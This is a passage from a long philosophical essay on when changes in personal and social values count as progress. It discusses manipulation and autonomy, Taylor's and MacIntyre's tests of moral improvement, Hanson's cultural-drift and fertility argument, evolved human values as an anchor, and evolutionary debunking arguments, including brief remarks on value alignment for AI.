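- For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators have just transformed his values suddenly and radically, without his consent and through no fault of his own, so that the act now appeals to him.
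- As a result, either he can't bring himself to do otherwise, or whatever ability he has to do otherwise comes only from implanted values that are radically unlike his old ones.

Mele's central cases are more extreme than Beth's. In one, manipulators give the values of a ruthless killer to a woman who worked for years to become kind. Beth probably doesn't meet the first condition, since her old values didn't stop her from ever wanting to work late.

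Mele's requirement is negative, in that a person's history must not include a certain kind of interference. A positive requirement would be that her history include something good, such as a period in which she shaped her own character. Mele is wary of positive requirements because of imaginary beings like Athena, who is created by magic as an adult, with a full set of beliefs and values that she can drop at will. Athena has no history, and Mele leaves open whether she could be responsible for her first action.

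A negative requirement suits upbringing much better. Daniel's hatred of waste passes because his parents didn't erase earlier values that he had worked to acquire. But much else passes too, including any change that advertisers, preachers or social media bring about gradually.

Mele thinks manipulation can matter even when the person manipulated is a young child. Suppose Mickey is a nice little boy who isn't yet responsible for his values. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a nasty child, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks a child's starting values are dumb luck, so for him it makes no difference how Mickey got them. Mele replies that it would still seem unfair to blame Mickey. Before the manipulation, Mickey had noticed some consequences of what he did and adjusted his behaviour, so he had a small part in making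 himself nice.

If Mele is right, upbringing affects how much a child shares in forming his values. Parents who let him see the results of his actions and answer when he asks why give him a larger share than parents who hit him for asking. This is close to Ammann's idea of being able to change course, limited to what a child can do.

How a change came about is especially important when judging whole societies. If a society's values change mostly as the young replace the old, most people who hold a new value never held the old one, so there is no earlier adult self to consult. The investigator can only judge how they were brought up, and the test is least definite there. She can still check whether their schools let them hear the other side and whether they could disagree without losing much.

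### People who don't resist

People can be indoctrinated even when they reflect on the views they are taught and sincerely endorse them. *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) argues that none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain what is wrong with this kind of indoctrination, and proposes a further condition about the person's emotions, including her emotional dependence on others. A lonely recruit to a cult may reason well about its doctrines but never seriously consider rejecting them, because she would lose everyone who loves her. The condition is plausible, but people also depend emotionally on their families, so it has to distinguish a cult from a loving home.

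Conversely, people may hide their objections to a change, as in Kuran's village, so an investigator who sees no resistance can't conclude that there was none.

In later work, Christman replaced resistance in his condition with what Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, discusses as "non-alienation". Roughly, a value is a person's own if it wouldn't feel alien to her once she reflected on how she got it. The investigator can test this by telling Beth what the dean did. If Beth is horrified and starts to doubt her new devotion, it wasn't fully hers. But Beth now cares about work as much as Ann does, so she might just as well be grateful to the dean.

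People can also consent to manipulation. Christman himself remarks in *Autonomy and Personal History* that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. Suppose Beth is tired of being idle and asks the neuroscientists to change her. She agrees to the procedure, so Mele's third condition doesn't apply, and it seems wrong to call the result an imposition. Gandhi also takes each pill voluntarily. He could stop after any of them, so he passes Ammann's test if that is all it requires. But the pills take away his wish to stop. To rule out his case, the test would have to require that he stay willing to reconsider, as well as able to. That would make it much stricter, because many innocent changes, such as becoming a parent, also make people less willing to reconsider.

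One could respond by requiring much better reflection. But Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, worries that even his own emphasis on reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that weak standards of rational reflection face fatal counterexamples, while stronger ones exclude people who are clearly autonomous. It proposes dropping reflection and counting people as autonomous when their actions flow from their substantive commitments. That describes most people well, but Beth's actions now flow from her commitments too, so we would still have to distinguish her from Ann by the source of their commitments.

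Finally, people can talk themselves into bad values. Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel reads a lot of philosophy, argues with friends who disagree, and concludes that pity is a weakness. He isn't deceiving himself, nobody has pushed him, and he could stop at any point, so he passes every version of the test. Ammann would accept this, since she thinks legitimacy depends only on the process. But if values should change only for a good reason, we have to ask whether Daniel reached his contempt for pity on his own and also compare it with what he believed before.

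### Removing a confusion

That comparison seems to need a standard that both Daniels accept, and there may be none. The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in "Explanation and Practical Reason", reprinted in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), that we can often compare views without one. He thinks a moral argument doesn't have to start from principles that nobody could reject. Most moral arguments are about whether one view is better than another, and we can sometimes settle that by looking at the change from one to the other.

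In one of Taylor's examples, a man called Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Then he realises that people can do both, and he no longer doubts that he loves her. Joe can be confident that his new view of his feelings is better than the old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. He doesn't need to compare both views with an independent record of what he felt.

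As a procedure, the test has three steps:

1. Describe the move from the old view to the new one. Did it resolve a contradiction, clear up a confusion, or take account of something important that the old view ignored?
2. Try to describe the move in the other direction in the same way.
3. If the first description works and the second doesn't, the new view is better than the old one. It may still be wrong.

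Jim Rutt's change of mind about gay men passes the test. He met gay colleagues and saw that they were decent people, which his old view had left out. To go back, he would have to forget them or ignore what he knew, and that would not clear up a confusion. A random change fails because there is no reason to move in either direction.

Ruth's case is harder because opposite changes can both pass the first step. Suppose that after her inheritance she notices that throwing out a stale loaf still frightens her, as if it could make her poor. She realizes that she had confused waste with poverty and stops minding waste, which seems like a gain. Now imagine a woman who has always been rich and careless. One day she thinks about the people who grew the wheat and the people who have no bread, and she begins to mind waste because she has noticed something she used to ignore. The test can't rank the two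 views, but it does suggest that each woman has seen something the other missed, and that the best view might be to mind waste without being afraid of it.

Taylor's method needs some common ground, and he thinks there is usually more of it than people expect. He points out that even the Nazis didn't openly reject the rule against murder. They made excuses, such as claiming that their victims weren't fully human or were a deadly threat. Someone who argues like this accepts the rule but claims an exception, which a critic can attack.

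Sometimes the test turns a dispute about values into a dispute about what the world is like. In 1757, executioners in Paris tortured Robert-François Damiens in public and had horses pull him apart, because he had tried to kill Louis XV. Taylor suggests that this made sense to people who believed that such a crime violated a cosmic order and that the punishment had to restore it. Without that belief, people lose the main reason for the torture and have more reason to care about the pain. If there never was such an order, the change corrected an error. Anyone who still believes in it will say that modern people have forgotten something, and the two sides will have to argue about whether the order exists before they can settle anything about punishment.

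### Explaining the old view's failure

Taylor drew on Alasdair MacIntyre, whose 1977 essay "Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science" sets a higher standard. MacIntyre begins with ordinary shocks. For example, a man believes his employers and colleagues value him highly, and then his employers fire him. He has to work out what they all really thought of him and how he could have been so wrong. He resolves the crisis when he finds a story that explains both.

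MacIntyre thinks science advances in the same way. In his view, Galileo's physics was better than what came before partly because people who accepted it could understand why earlier physicists had run into trouble and why their theories had still seemed credible. So a new view has to solve the problems the old one couldn't, and explain why the old one failed to solve them. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre adds that the two views must have some continuity, so that people can see the new one as an answer to their old questions.

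Requiring a new view to explain why the old one failed rules out some changes that pass other tests. The man who lost his job might decide that he never cared about it. That would make him feel better, but it wouldn't explain why he had misread his colleagues for years. The fox passed the test of changed circumstances, but he would also have to explain why he ever thought the grapes were sweet and why he discovered his mistake just after he failed to reach them.

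MacIntyre's standard is also hard to meet, because the old view has to be failing on its own terms. In the Greek farmer's village, people who believed in the authority of husbands may have faced no question they couldn't answer. Everyone, perhaps including the wife, could explain why she carried the sack. If so, there was no crisis for a belief in equality to resolve.

Philip Kitcher looks for problems in people's lives as well as in their theories. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a kind of social technology. Our distant ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably enough to avoid constant quarrels. Kitcher thinks they began to agree on rules to make up for these failures of altruism, and that one kind of moral progress is getting better at this. He measures progress by the problems people have overcome rather than by how close they are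 to a perfect morality, much as doctors can know that medicine has improved without knowing what perfect health would be.

Amanda Roth defends a related account, drawing heavily on Dewey, in "Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving" (2012). On her account, a change in moral views is progress when it resolves the problem that made people question their earlier view. Neither her account nor Kitcher's requires moral facts that exist independently of people's problems, so subjectivists and constructivists can use both accounts too.

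On Kitcher's account, the village had a problem all along if the wife's complaint would have stood up in a well-informed conversation that included her. That seems a better verdict than MacIntyre's, but it relies on a complaint she may never have made. In his later book *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher discusses people who have learned to accept their own bad treatment, like Nussbaum's women without clean water. He has to appeal to what they would say if they saw their situation clearly, which brings back the difficulty of choosing an idealisation.

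Kitcher appeals to the original purpose of ethics, but it isn't obvious why that purpose should have authority over us, even if the first rules did exist to stop quarrels in small bands. Nobody judges a modern wine by the reasons people first made fermented drinks. Kitcher can reply, correctly, that failures of altruism still cause much of our misery, but then the misery is the reason to reduce them, and their history adds little.

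### Stories that winners tell

Almost anyone who has changed her values can describe the change as the correction of an error. A cult recruit says her ego used to confuse her. Ruth could defend her love of antique clocks by saying she had been blind to craftsmanship. Societies do this too. The people who write the history usually hold the new values and tend to remember the old ones as confused. The defenders of the old values are often dead, and few people ask those still alive for their version, in which the new values are the error.

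The objection is serious, but some of these stories are better than others. When historians say that a change solved a problem, they can check whether people complained of it before the change. If the old society's diaries and sermons are full of attempts to get round the problem, the winners didn't invent it. Historians can also ask the most capable defender of the old values they can find to attempt the second step of Taylor's test. The recruit's story does badly here, because her family can describe her leaving the cult as a recovery from confusion at least as convincingly as she can describe joining it as one.

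MacIntyre's own work shows that people can use this kind of reasoning to criticize the view that won. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that modern moral philosophy went wrong when it gave up Aristotle's idea that human life has a purpose. He thought it kept many of the old moral rules but could no longer explain why anyone should follow them, and that this is why modern moral disputes never end. Many philosophers reject his history.

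Progress is harder to judge when people disagree about what the problem was. In the town that kept Sunday as a day of rest, the churchgoers might say that the problem was too little worship, and the small shopkeepers that it was too little trade. Dropping the custom solves the shopkeepers' problem and makes the churchgoers' worse. Each side can give an accurate account in which the change it prefers is progress. Kitcher would bring them together in an ideal conversation, which might help if, for example, the shopkeepers needed only a few hours of trade. But however well informed the two sides are, they may weigh worship and income differently, and then the investigator can report only that the change was progress on one problem and a loss on the other.

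A society can also make a problem disappear by changing the people who had it, as when a government gets everyone to stop valuing dissent. The citizens may later sincerely describe their old discontent as confusion, so it helps to look at who controlled the process. If the government jailed critics and rewrote the schoolbooks, the citizens' contentment is poor evidence that it solved anything.

### A useful drug

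Suppose a man called Martin despises the immigrants on his street. His doctor, who regrets this, secretly gives him a drug that suppresses fear for a few weeks. Martin stops feeling afraid when he passes his neighbours and begins to wonder why he thought so badly of them. He realises that he had been treating his fear as evidence that they were dangerous. He had no other evidence, and he comes to respect them.

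The change passes Taylor's test because Martin cleared up a confusion, and he could go back only by again mistaking his fear for evidence. It also meets MacIntyre's standard well, since Martin can explain both why he despised his neighbours and why doing so seemed reasonable. But it fails Christman's first condition, because Martin would have refused the drug if he had known about it, and Ammann's test, because he couldn't stop a process he didn't know had begun.

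The doctor wronged Martin, but that is no reason for Martin to go back to despising his neighbours. His reason to respect them doesn't depend on how he came to notice it, just as the evidence for benzene's structure doesn't depend on Kekulé's daydream. He can check this reason himself when the drug wears off and his fear returns. If he can feel the fear and still see that it isn't evidence about his neighbours, the new value is his own from then on, whatever the doctor did. If his contempt returns too, he may never have understood his mistake, and the drug may only have hidden it.

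## Fitness and biological limits

A society could pass every test of process and still die out. Suppose everyone in a village decides that it is wrong to have children, after a well-informed discussion in which nobody feels any pressure. Their earlier selves might have respected the decision, but within about a century the village will be empty. Dearnaley's suggestion that a changed value should keep some tie to the values humans evolved with, or to biological fitness, could catch this. It covers three different proposals:

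- **Fitness as a floor:** reject a value if a society that holds it would die out.
- **Fitness as the goal:** prefer whichever value leads to more descendants.
- **Human nature as an anchor:** reject a value if it strays too far from what people evolved to care about, whatever it does to the number of descendants.

These proposals often give different results. If fitness is the goal, a man who fathers five hundred children through sperm banks and never meets any of them does extremely well. A couple who use contraception and dote on their three children do much worse by that standard, even though their affection is very typical of human nature and they stay above the floor, as the man does.

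### How selection worked on cultures

Robin Hanson's worry that modern cultures change their deepest values too freely rests on an argument about selection, which he sets out in *Our Big Oops*:

1. Humans owe their success to copying one another. Groups whose practices suit their conditions last longer and spread, so good practices accumulate.
2. This works only if there are many different cultures and the badly adapted ones often fail. The faster conditions and cultures change, the more variety and failure it takes.
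3. Three hundred years ago there was plenty of both. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures had little to do with one another and were reluctant to change. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, so conditions changed slowly too. When a culture went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it, because famine, disease and war were common.
4. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and elites around the world have come to share a single culture. Wealth, health and peace keep badly adapted cultures alive. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for big cultural changes.
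5. So selection no longer weeds out bad changes in shared norms, and most of the recent ones are not adaptive.

A simple model shows why the balance matters. Suppose that in each generation a share u of the well-adapted cultures goes wrong, while a share k of the badly adapted ones collapses and well-adapted neighbours take their place. If m is the share of cultures that are badly adapted, it settles where the two flows are equal:

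u(1 − m) = km, so m = u / (u + k)

If 2 per cent of well-adapted cultures become badly adapted in each generation, and well-adapted neighbours replace the 18 per cent of badly adapted ones that collapse, a tenth of all cultures are badly adapted at any time. If the two rates are swapped, nine tenths are. If there is only one culture, it has no neighbours to replace it when it becomes badly adapted.

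Hanson limits his claim to norms that people can't easily vary on their own. He thinks business and technology are still improving quickly because, for example, a restaurant can try a new menu and close if nobody likes it. But a couple can't decide by themselves what their society admires or at what age most people marry.

He also claims that selection acted mainly on the practices closest to action, such as how to prepare food or when to marry, and much less on the general goals that people cite to justify them. If people now derive new rules for marriage from an old goal, such as happiness, those rules are still untested.

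*How should people approach traditions?* gives an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich of how this can go wrong. Some peoples in the Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, after a long process of scraping, washing and waiting. A mother who decided that the process was for removing the bitter taste might find a quicker way to do that and have more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family would begin to show symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning. She reasoned sensibly from the goal she could see, but nobody could tell which steps mattered by looking at them.

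This is a good reason to be careful with new rules, but it supports old ones less than it might seem to. The manioc process is still useful because the root still contains the poison it removes, whereas many old rules about marriage suited conditions that no longer exist. Selection between groups also favours whatever helps a group survive, and a group can survive for a long time while half its members do the heavy work.

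### Births

Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is the falling birth rate. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women worldwide were having about 2.25 children each in 2024, down from about 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. The UN expected the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

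A low birth rate has large effects if it lasts. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before. After ten generations, or a little under 300 years, the population would be less than 2 per cent of its original size.

Some groups are growing quickly. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, numbered about 178,000 in 2000 and about 411,000 in 2025, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. They are doubling roughly every 21 years, and at that rate they would match today's world population in about 300 years. Hanson gives a similar doubling time for the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. He suggests that such groups could dominate the world in a few centuries, just as, he says, Christians took over the Roman Empire by growing this fast for three centuries.

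This calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose women in an insular group have six children on average, 85 per cent of the children stay in the group, and a generation lasts 28 years. Each couple then contributes 5.1 members to the next generation, and the group doubles about every 21 years, as the Amish do. If the women have four children and 60 per cent stay, each couple contributes 2.4 members, and the group takes about 106 years to double. At that rate, the Amish would need about 1,500 years to reach the world's present population. If only half of the four children stay, the group stops growing.

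Both numbers could easily fall. As farmland gets more expensive, more young people may have to work among outsiders, and more of them may leave. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggests that as these groups grow, parts of them may become liberal and split off, leaving the world much as it is now. Hanson told one reader of his blog that he had called his forecast a "straightforward projection" to signal that it was naive. He claims only that it is more likely than any other equally detailed scenario, not that it is very likely. When many scenarios are possible, even the most likely one can have a very low probability.

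### Would innovation stop?

Hanson also predicts that innovation will slow to a stop as the population shrinks. In the standard economic models he relies on, people produce ideas, so a smaller population produces fewer of them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay that followed an interview with him, calls this the weakest part of his argument. It points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, says his results are "not a forecast". It also notes that innovation has been uneven across history, with Britain making an extraordinary number of discoveries during the Industrial Revolution despite its fairly small population.

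The same essay quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution. Boyd argues that innovation now depends less on population size than it did when ideas spread informally through villages, because societies have built institutions to produce it. He would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but says 10 billion is a lot. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrives before the decline gets too deep, but doubts it will arrive in time. In the essay's view, this is too pessimistic.

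Even if Hanson is wrong about innovation, he could be right about the floor, because a society that invents a great deal will still die out if it never again has enough children. But its members would have more time and tools to change course, and people who notice that their towns are emptying may well do so.

### Drift or direction?

Several of Hanson's readers object to the word "drift", because biologists use it for random change, whereas the changes he complains about mostly go one way, towards more leisure and fewer children. Hanson accepts that some of the changes have a direction. He thinks cultures can move at random away from practices that worked, but can also return towards the human nature that selection had moved them away from. Foragers who became farmers had to learn hard work, self-control and obedience. Now that people who lack these habits no longer suffer famine and war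 as a result, Hanson expects people to become more like foragers again, with more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and fertility.

A slide like this may be a response to changed circumstances. One reader remarks that it is reasonable for people to spend more time on pleasure as they get richer. If the old V(s) gives pleasure more weight in those conditions, the change passes the test of changed circumstances. People may also have fewer children than their great-grandparents did because more children now survive, schooling costs more and women can earn good wages. As Stigler and Becker would say, they might want the same things as their great-grandparents and be responding to different prices.

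This doesn't answer Hanson, though. A response to changed circumstances can be consistent with what people cared about before and still take a society below the floor. Each couple can have a good reason to stop at one child, but if every couple does, the population halves in each generation. The test of changed circumstances only compares the response with people's earlier values, so it doesn't show whether the society will survive.

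Another reader objects that Hanson confuses the spread of ideas with the birth of people. Slavery went out of favour because people changed their minds, without slaveholders dying out. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and kept up their numbers through converts and adopted orphans. They have almost disappeared, but Catholic monks have lasted for well over a thousand years in much the same way. So a value can survive even if its holders have no children, as long as other people have children and some of those children adopt it.

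This means that an investigator can't apply the floor to a value without knowing how many people will hold it and for how long. Celibacy passes when a few thousand monks practise it but not when everybody does. A birth rate of 1.4 children per woman for fifty years shrinks a society, but only a rate that stays below replacement indefinitely ends it. So applying the floor requires a forecast over centuries, and the disputes about the Amish show how unreliable such forecasts are.

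### Who should mind dying out?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a deeper problem with Hanson's request that people look at their culture from the outside, as one competitor among many. From that viewpoint, if the Amish replace liberal Westerners, selection is working as it should. The outcomes Hanson says he would regret, such as the loss of liberal norms and several centuries with little innovation, are losses only by the values of the culture that disappears.

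Hanson replied in the comments that this is his point. Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian culture from replacing it, and he takes the outside view only to show people that something threatens what they love. In *Our Big Oops* he gives the same reason to people who don't care about being adaptive. Lineages with maladaptive behaviour "go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs that line to continue.

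This is an argument for the floor, with survival as a means. Ruth may want her great-grandchildren to live in a free country, which requires that she have great-grandchildren. It doesn't follow that she should prefer a hundred great-grandchildren under a tyrant to five in a republic. Nothing in Hanson's reasoning supports fitness as the goal, and hardly anyone seems to accept that goal once they see that it ranks the sperm donor above the devoted parents.

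The floor also gives a person no reason to give up everything she wants her descendants to have. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out a circularity. People want to save the most precious parts of their culture from selection, but on Hanson's account, they endangered their culture by refusing to let selection decide. If a society could survive only by abandoning freedom, people who wanted it to survive for the sake of freedom would lose that reason for saving it, though they might have others, such as affection for their grandchildren. The case for the floor is therefore strongest when a small change would be enough, for example if parents could have the third child they already say they want.

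### An anchor in evolved values

Dearnaley emphasizes human nature more than fitness. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F, and the compromises that let people live in groups, such as a sense of fairness. He offers this definition as a guide to what an AI should learn about rather than a finished list, because much of evolutionary psychology, he admits, still consists of plausible guesses.

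Dearnaley expects evolved values to give only a partial ordering of outcomes, which leaves some questions unsettled. Everyone intuitively prefers a world with people in it to one where something has killed them all, and intuitions about incest are nearly as clear. But evolved values don't determine how much freedom to give up for how much social cohesion, so societies can differ on that without departing from human nature. Some evolved values may also be conditional. Dearnaley mentions the possibility that people who grow up when their society is in danger give more weight to cohesion for the rest of their lives.

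As a test, the anchor compares a proposed value with the intuitions that nearly all humans share. The value fails if it reverses a clear ranking, and otherwise it passes. If evolved intuitions also pull people back when their culture strays, they could supply the weak pull that kept random drift within bounds in the arrow model. Dearnaley thinks they currently do this.

But evolved values often work against fitness now. People evolved to like sugar and fat when both were scarce, and many now eat enough of them to develop diabetes. People also evolved to want sex and to love their children, but have no comparable desire for many descendants, which may be one reason birth rates fell once contraception was available. The anchor and the floor even conflict on Hanson's account, because he thinks farming societies prospered by moving people away from their natural laziness and selfishness, and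 an anchor in human nature would hold them closer to both.

For values like the love of sugar, Dearnaley proposes adding "more evolved" to Yudkowsky's list of improvements, though perhaps only to a limited degree. This brings back the difficulty of choosing an idealisation. A person perfectly adapted to modern life might lose the taste for sugar, but might also lose the taste for solitude if people who like to be alone have fewer children.

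### Moving the anchor

Human nature can anchor values only while it stays fixed, and Dearnaley expects genetic engineering to change it. He imagines a society that decides, for no good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. Today most people who hate it would go on hating it, and the fashion would pass. With gene editing, they could have themselves altered to love it and pass the change on to their children. They could also edit aggression, faithfulness, or concern for strangers. In the arrow model, the pull would still exist, but it would draw people towards human nature as last edited.

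People already alter desires that evolution gave them. Millions take Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, because they would rather be thin or healthy than enjoy a large dinner. But they can stop taking it, and their children won't inherit the reduced appetite.

One repair is to fix a date and compare every later value with human nature as it was then, but this has the same drawback as the founders' veto. Dearnaley thinks he would probably vote to make psychopathy rarer, and to make it easier for people to care about more than a small circle. Both changes would depart from human nature as it is. To explain why these departures are good and the craze for blue cheese is bad, he needs some standard other than human nature at the fixed date.

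### Seven rules in sixty societies

The best evidence about what the anchor might hold comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. From the mathematics of games in which everyone can gain by cooperating, they derived seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should consider good:

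- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting what others already possess

They tested this on ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies, which earlier researchers had chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. They looked for passages that showed whether people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad, and found 962 such judgements. In all but one, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

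This agreement is impressive, but it is limited evidence for an anchor. Curry and his colleagues looked only for the seven behaviours their theory predicted, so they could not have discovered other shared values. When an ethnographer didn't mention a rule, Curry's team couldn't tell whether the society lacked it or the ethnographer hadn't asked. The agreement also doesn't show that people evolved to hold these values. Every society has to settle disputes over property, and different societies could have worked out similar rules independently, much as they invented boats. The theory allows for both biological and cultural solutions.

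The study also didn't establish how people rank the seven rules when they conflict, and most moral disagreement is about that ranking. The Greek farmer and his critics may both believe in helping one's family, in deference and in fair shares. They disagree about whether deference to a husband outweighs a wife's claim to ride the donkey. If these seven rules were the anchor, almost every society anthropologists have described would pass, including those that kept slaves. The rules could rule out a bizarre future in which people despised gratitude and courage, but they would be little help in judging the changes people actually argue over.

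### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. All three proposals face this objection. Humans evolved to like sugar, but that doesn't show that they ought to eat it, and if a value helps its holders have more children, that doesn't show that it is good.

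Dearnaley answers in another post, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*. He argues that physics and chemistry describe nothing that has goals, while psychology describes creatures that have many, so goals must have entered the world somewhere in between. He attributes this to evolution, since organisms that acted as if they were trying to stay alive left more descendants. Social animals also evolved expectations about how group members should treat one another. He compares the resulting "ought" with the one in engineering, where a builder ought to use a stronger beam because nobody wants the bridge to fall down.

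He concedes that this leaves out the sense of "ought" in which a moral rule has authority over people whether or not they want to follow it, and he says he isn't interested in discussing that sense. His answer explains why people have goals but gives them no reason to keep them, and the engineer's "ought" applies only because someone already wants the bridge to stand.

If Ruth wants her family to continue, she has a reason to avoid a way of life that would end it. The "ought" comes from her wish, and biology only determines what the wish requires. The few people who sincerely don't mind whether anyone lives after them have no such reason.

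The anchor is harder to defend in this way. A subjectivist can say that evolved values matter because people care about them, but the same is true of values people learned from their parents. Ruth may care more about free speech, an idea foragers didn't have, than about flowers. A subjectivist who gives evolved values a special role has to show that they are harder to change, or that people would be miserable without them. Both may often be true, but then these facts about human happiness support the value, however old it is.

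### Hostility to outsiders

Evolved values may also include some that few people would choose as an anchor. A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that anyone who derives values from evolutionary psychology will probably end up with tribalism, because concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. The seven rules don't exclude tribalism, since someone can help his relatives, stand by his group and show courage while burning down the next village.

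Dearnaley could reply with his view that people evolved to count every member of their social group in questions of fairness, and that when everyone trades with everyone, the group is the whole human species. But trade doesn't make people regard one another as members of the same group. The Atlantic slave trade connected three continents, and the traders didn't treat the people they sold as partners.

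In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell try to explain the growth of inclusive morality, which extends moral concern to foreigners, other races and animals. Their opponents, whom they call "evoconservatives", argue that people evolved in small groups that competed with one another, so human nature sharply limits concern for outsiders. On this view, people can't sustain the equal concern for everyone that reformers ask of them.

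Buchanan and Powell accept much of the evolutionary story but reject the conclusion. They argue that natural selection would have favoured people who could adjust to their surroundings over people who were always hostile. Hostility was an advantage where strangers often brought disease or attacked, but a disadvantage where they brought goods and marriage partners. If human hostility depends on early surroundings, as the grasshoppers' colour does, then people who grow up safe from disease and attack can develop an inclusive morality without going against their nature. Buchanan and Powell call such a morality a luxury good, meaning that people can sustain it only when conditions are favourable.

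In terms of the test of changed circumstances, evoconservatives think V has a low maximum for concern about outsiders, whatever s is. Buchanan and Powell think V rises with safety. History counts against a very low maximum, since many countries now give foreigners legal rights and punish cruelty to animals, which would have astonished most earlier societies. An evoconservative can reply that these achievements are recent and might collapse. Buchanan and Powell would partly agree, because their theory also predicts that inclusion will shrink if people feel threatened, even by a false rumour.

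So biology may set conditions for moral change more than limits on it. This view is more hopeful than the evoconservative one, and it gives reformers practical work besides arguing, such as reducing disease and crime. But it is a theory about how an ability developed among people nobody can observe, and safety clearly isn't sufficient, since many slaveholders lived in comfort. The theory is also in tension with Hanson's diagnosis, because he blames peace and health for the end of selection on cultures, while Buchanan and Powell expect concern for strangers to grow under those same conditions.

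### When the origin of a value counts against it

The anchor treats an evolved origin as a point in a value's favour. A number of philosophers treat it as a point against. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and it is easy to see why creatures who thought so left more descendants. She then asks moral realists how this influence is related to the moral facts they believe in:

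- If there is no relation, selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people ended up with true beliefs about value.
- If there is a relation, the realist has to say what it is. Perhaps ancestors who could detect moral facts survived better. Street replies that this is poor science. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving grandchildren whether or not it is a fact that they ought to care, so the moral facts explain nothing.

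Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. She doesn't conclude that people should stop trusting their values. If she is right, it is no coincidence that people's values are roughly correct, because their attitudes help determine what is valuable.

Some realists answer that survival is good, at least usually. On their view, selection pushed people to value what helps them survive, so it pushed them towards the truth without their having to detect it. Street objects that this relies on a belief about the value of survival, the kind of belief selection would have produced whether or not it was true. Realists can fairly reply that nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them, but someone whose values were badly wrong could give the same reply.

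Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what arguments like Street's imply for people choosing values, particularly those choosing values for AI. They explain the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The discovery removes support for the belief without showing that it is false, as when Ruth learned that her friends had copied one another. Learning that selection produced a value without regard to truth would do the same to that value.

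How much people should revise their values depends on how many of those values the argument applies to. A global argument, such as Street's, applies to all values within some domain. In the most ambitious version, everyone's values are deeply mistaken and there is no way to correct them. Dale and Saad point out that this version gives no guidance, since any judgement about what to do next would be suspect too. They note that when an argument counts against a very large share of a person's beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to discard the beliefs.

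Local arguments cast doubt on only some values, so people can use their other values to correct those. Dale and Saad list several, including one against the belief that wrongdoers should suffer even when it does nobody any good, and one against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial benevolence, because natural selection has no obvious way of favouring people who care equally about everyone. If they are right, the most trustworthy values are the ones furthest from Dearnaley's anchor.

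But local arguments can be applied too broadly. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that learns to reject the preference for one's own species because it stems from tribal tendencies. The system might then reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family, since these may have a similar origin. A person could make the same mistake. She needs to know more than the origin of her evolved values to decide which to keep, because nearly all values have an evolutionary history if traced back far enough.

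Dale and Saad show that constructivists and subjectivists can't always ignore evolutionary explanations of values, even though they don't think values have to match any independent facts. Their example is someone who believes, as Ruth once did, that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that what is right for her is whatever she would accept after full and informed reflection. If she would drop the belief once she understood why humans evolved to have it, then the evolutionary facts count against the belief by her own standard.

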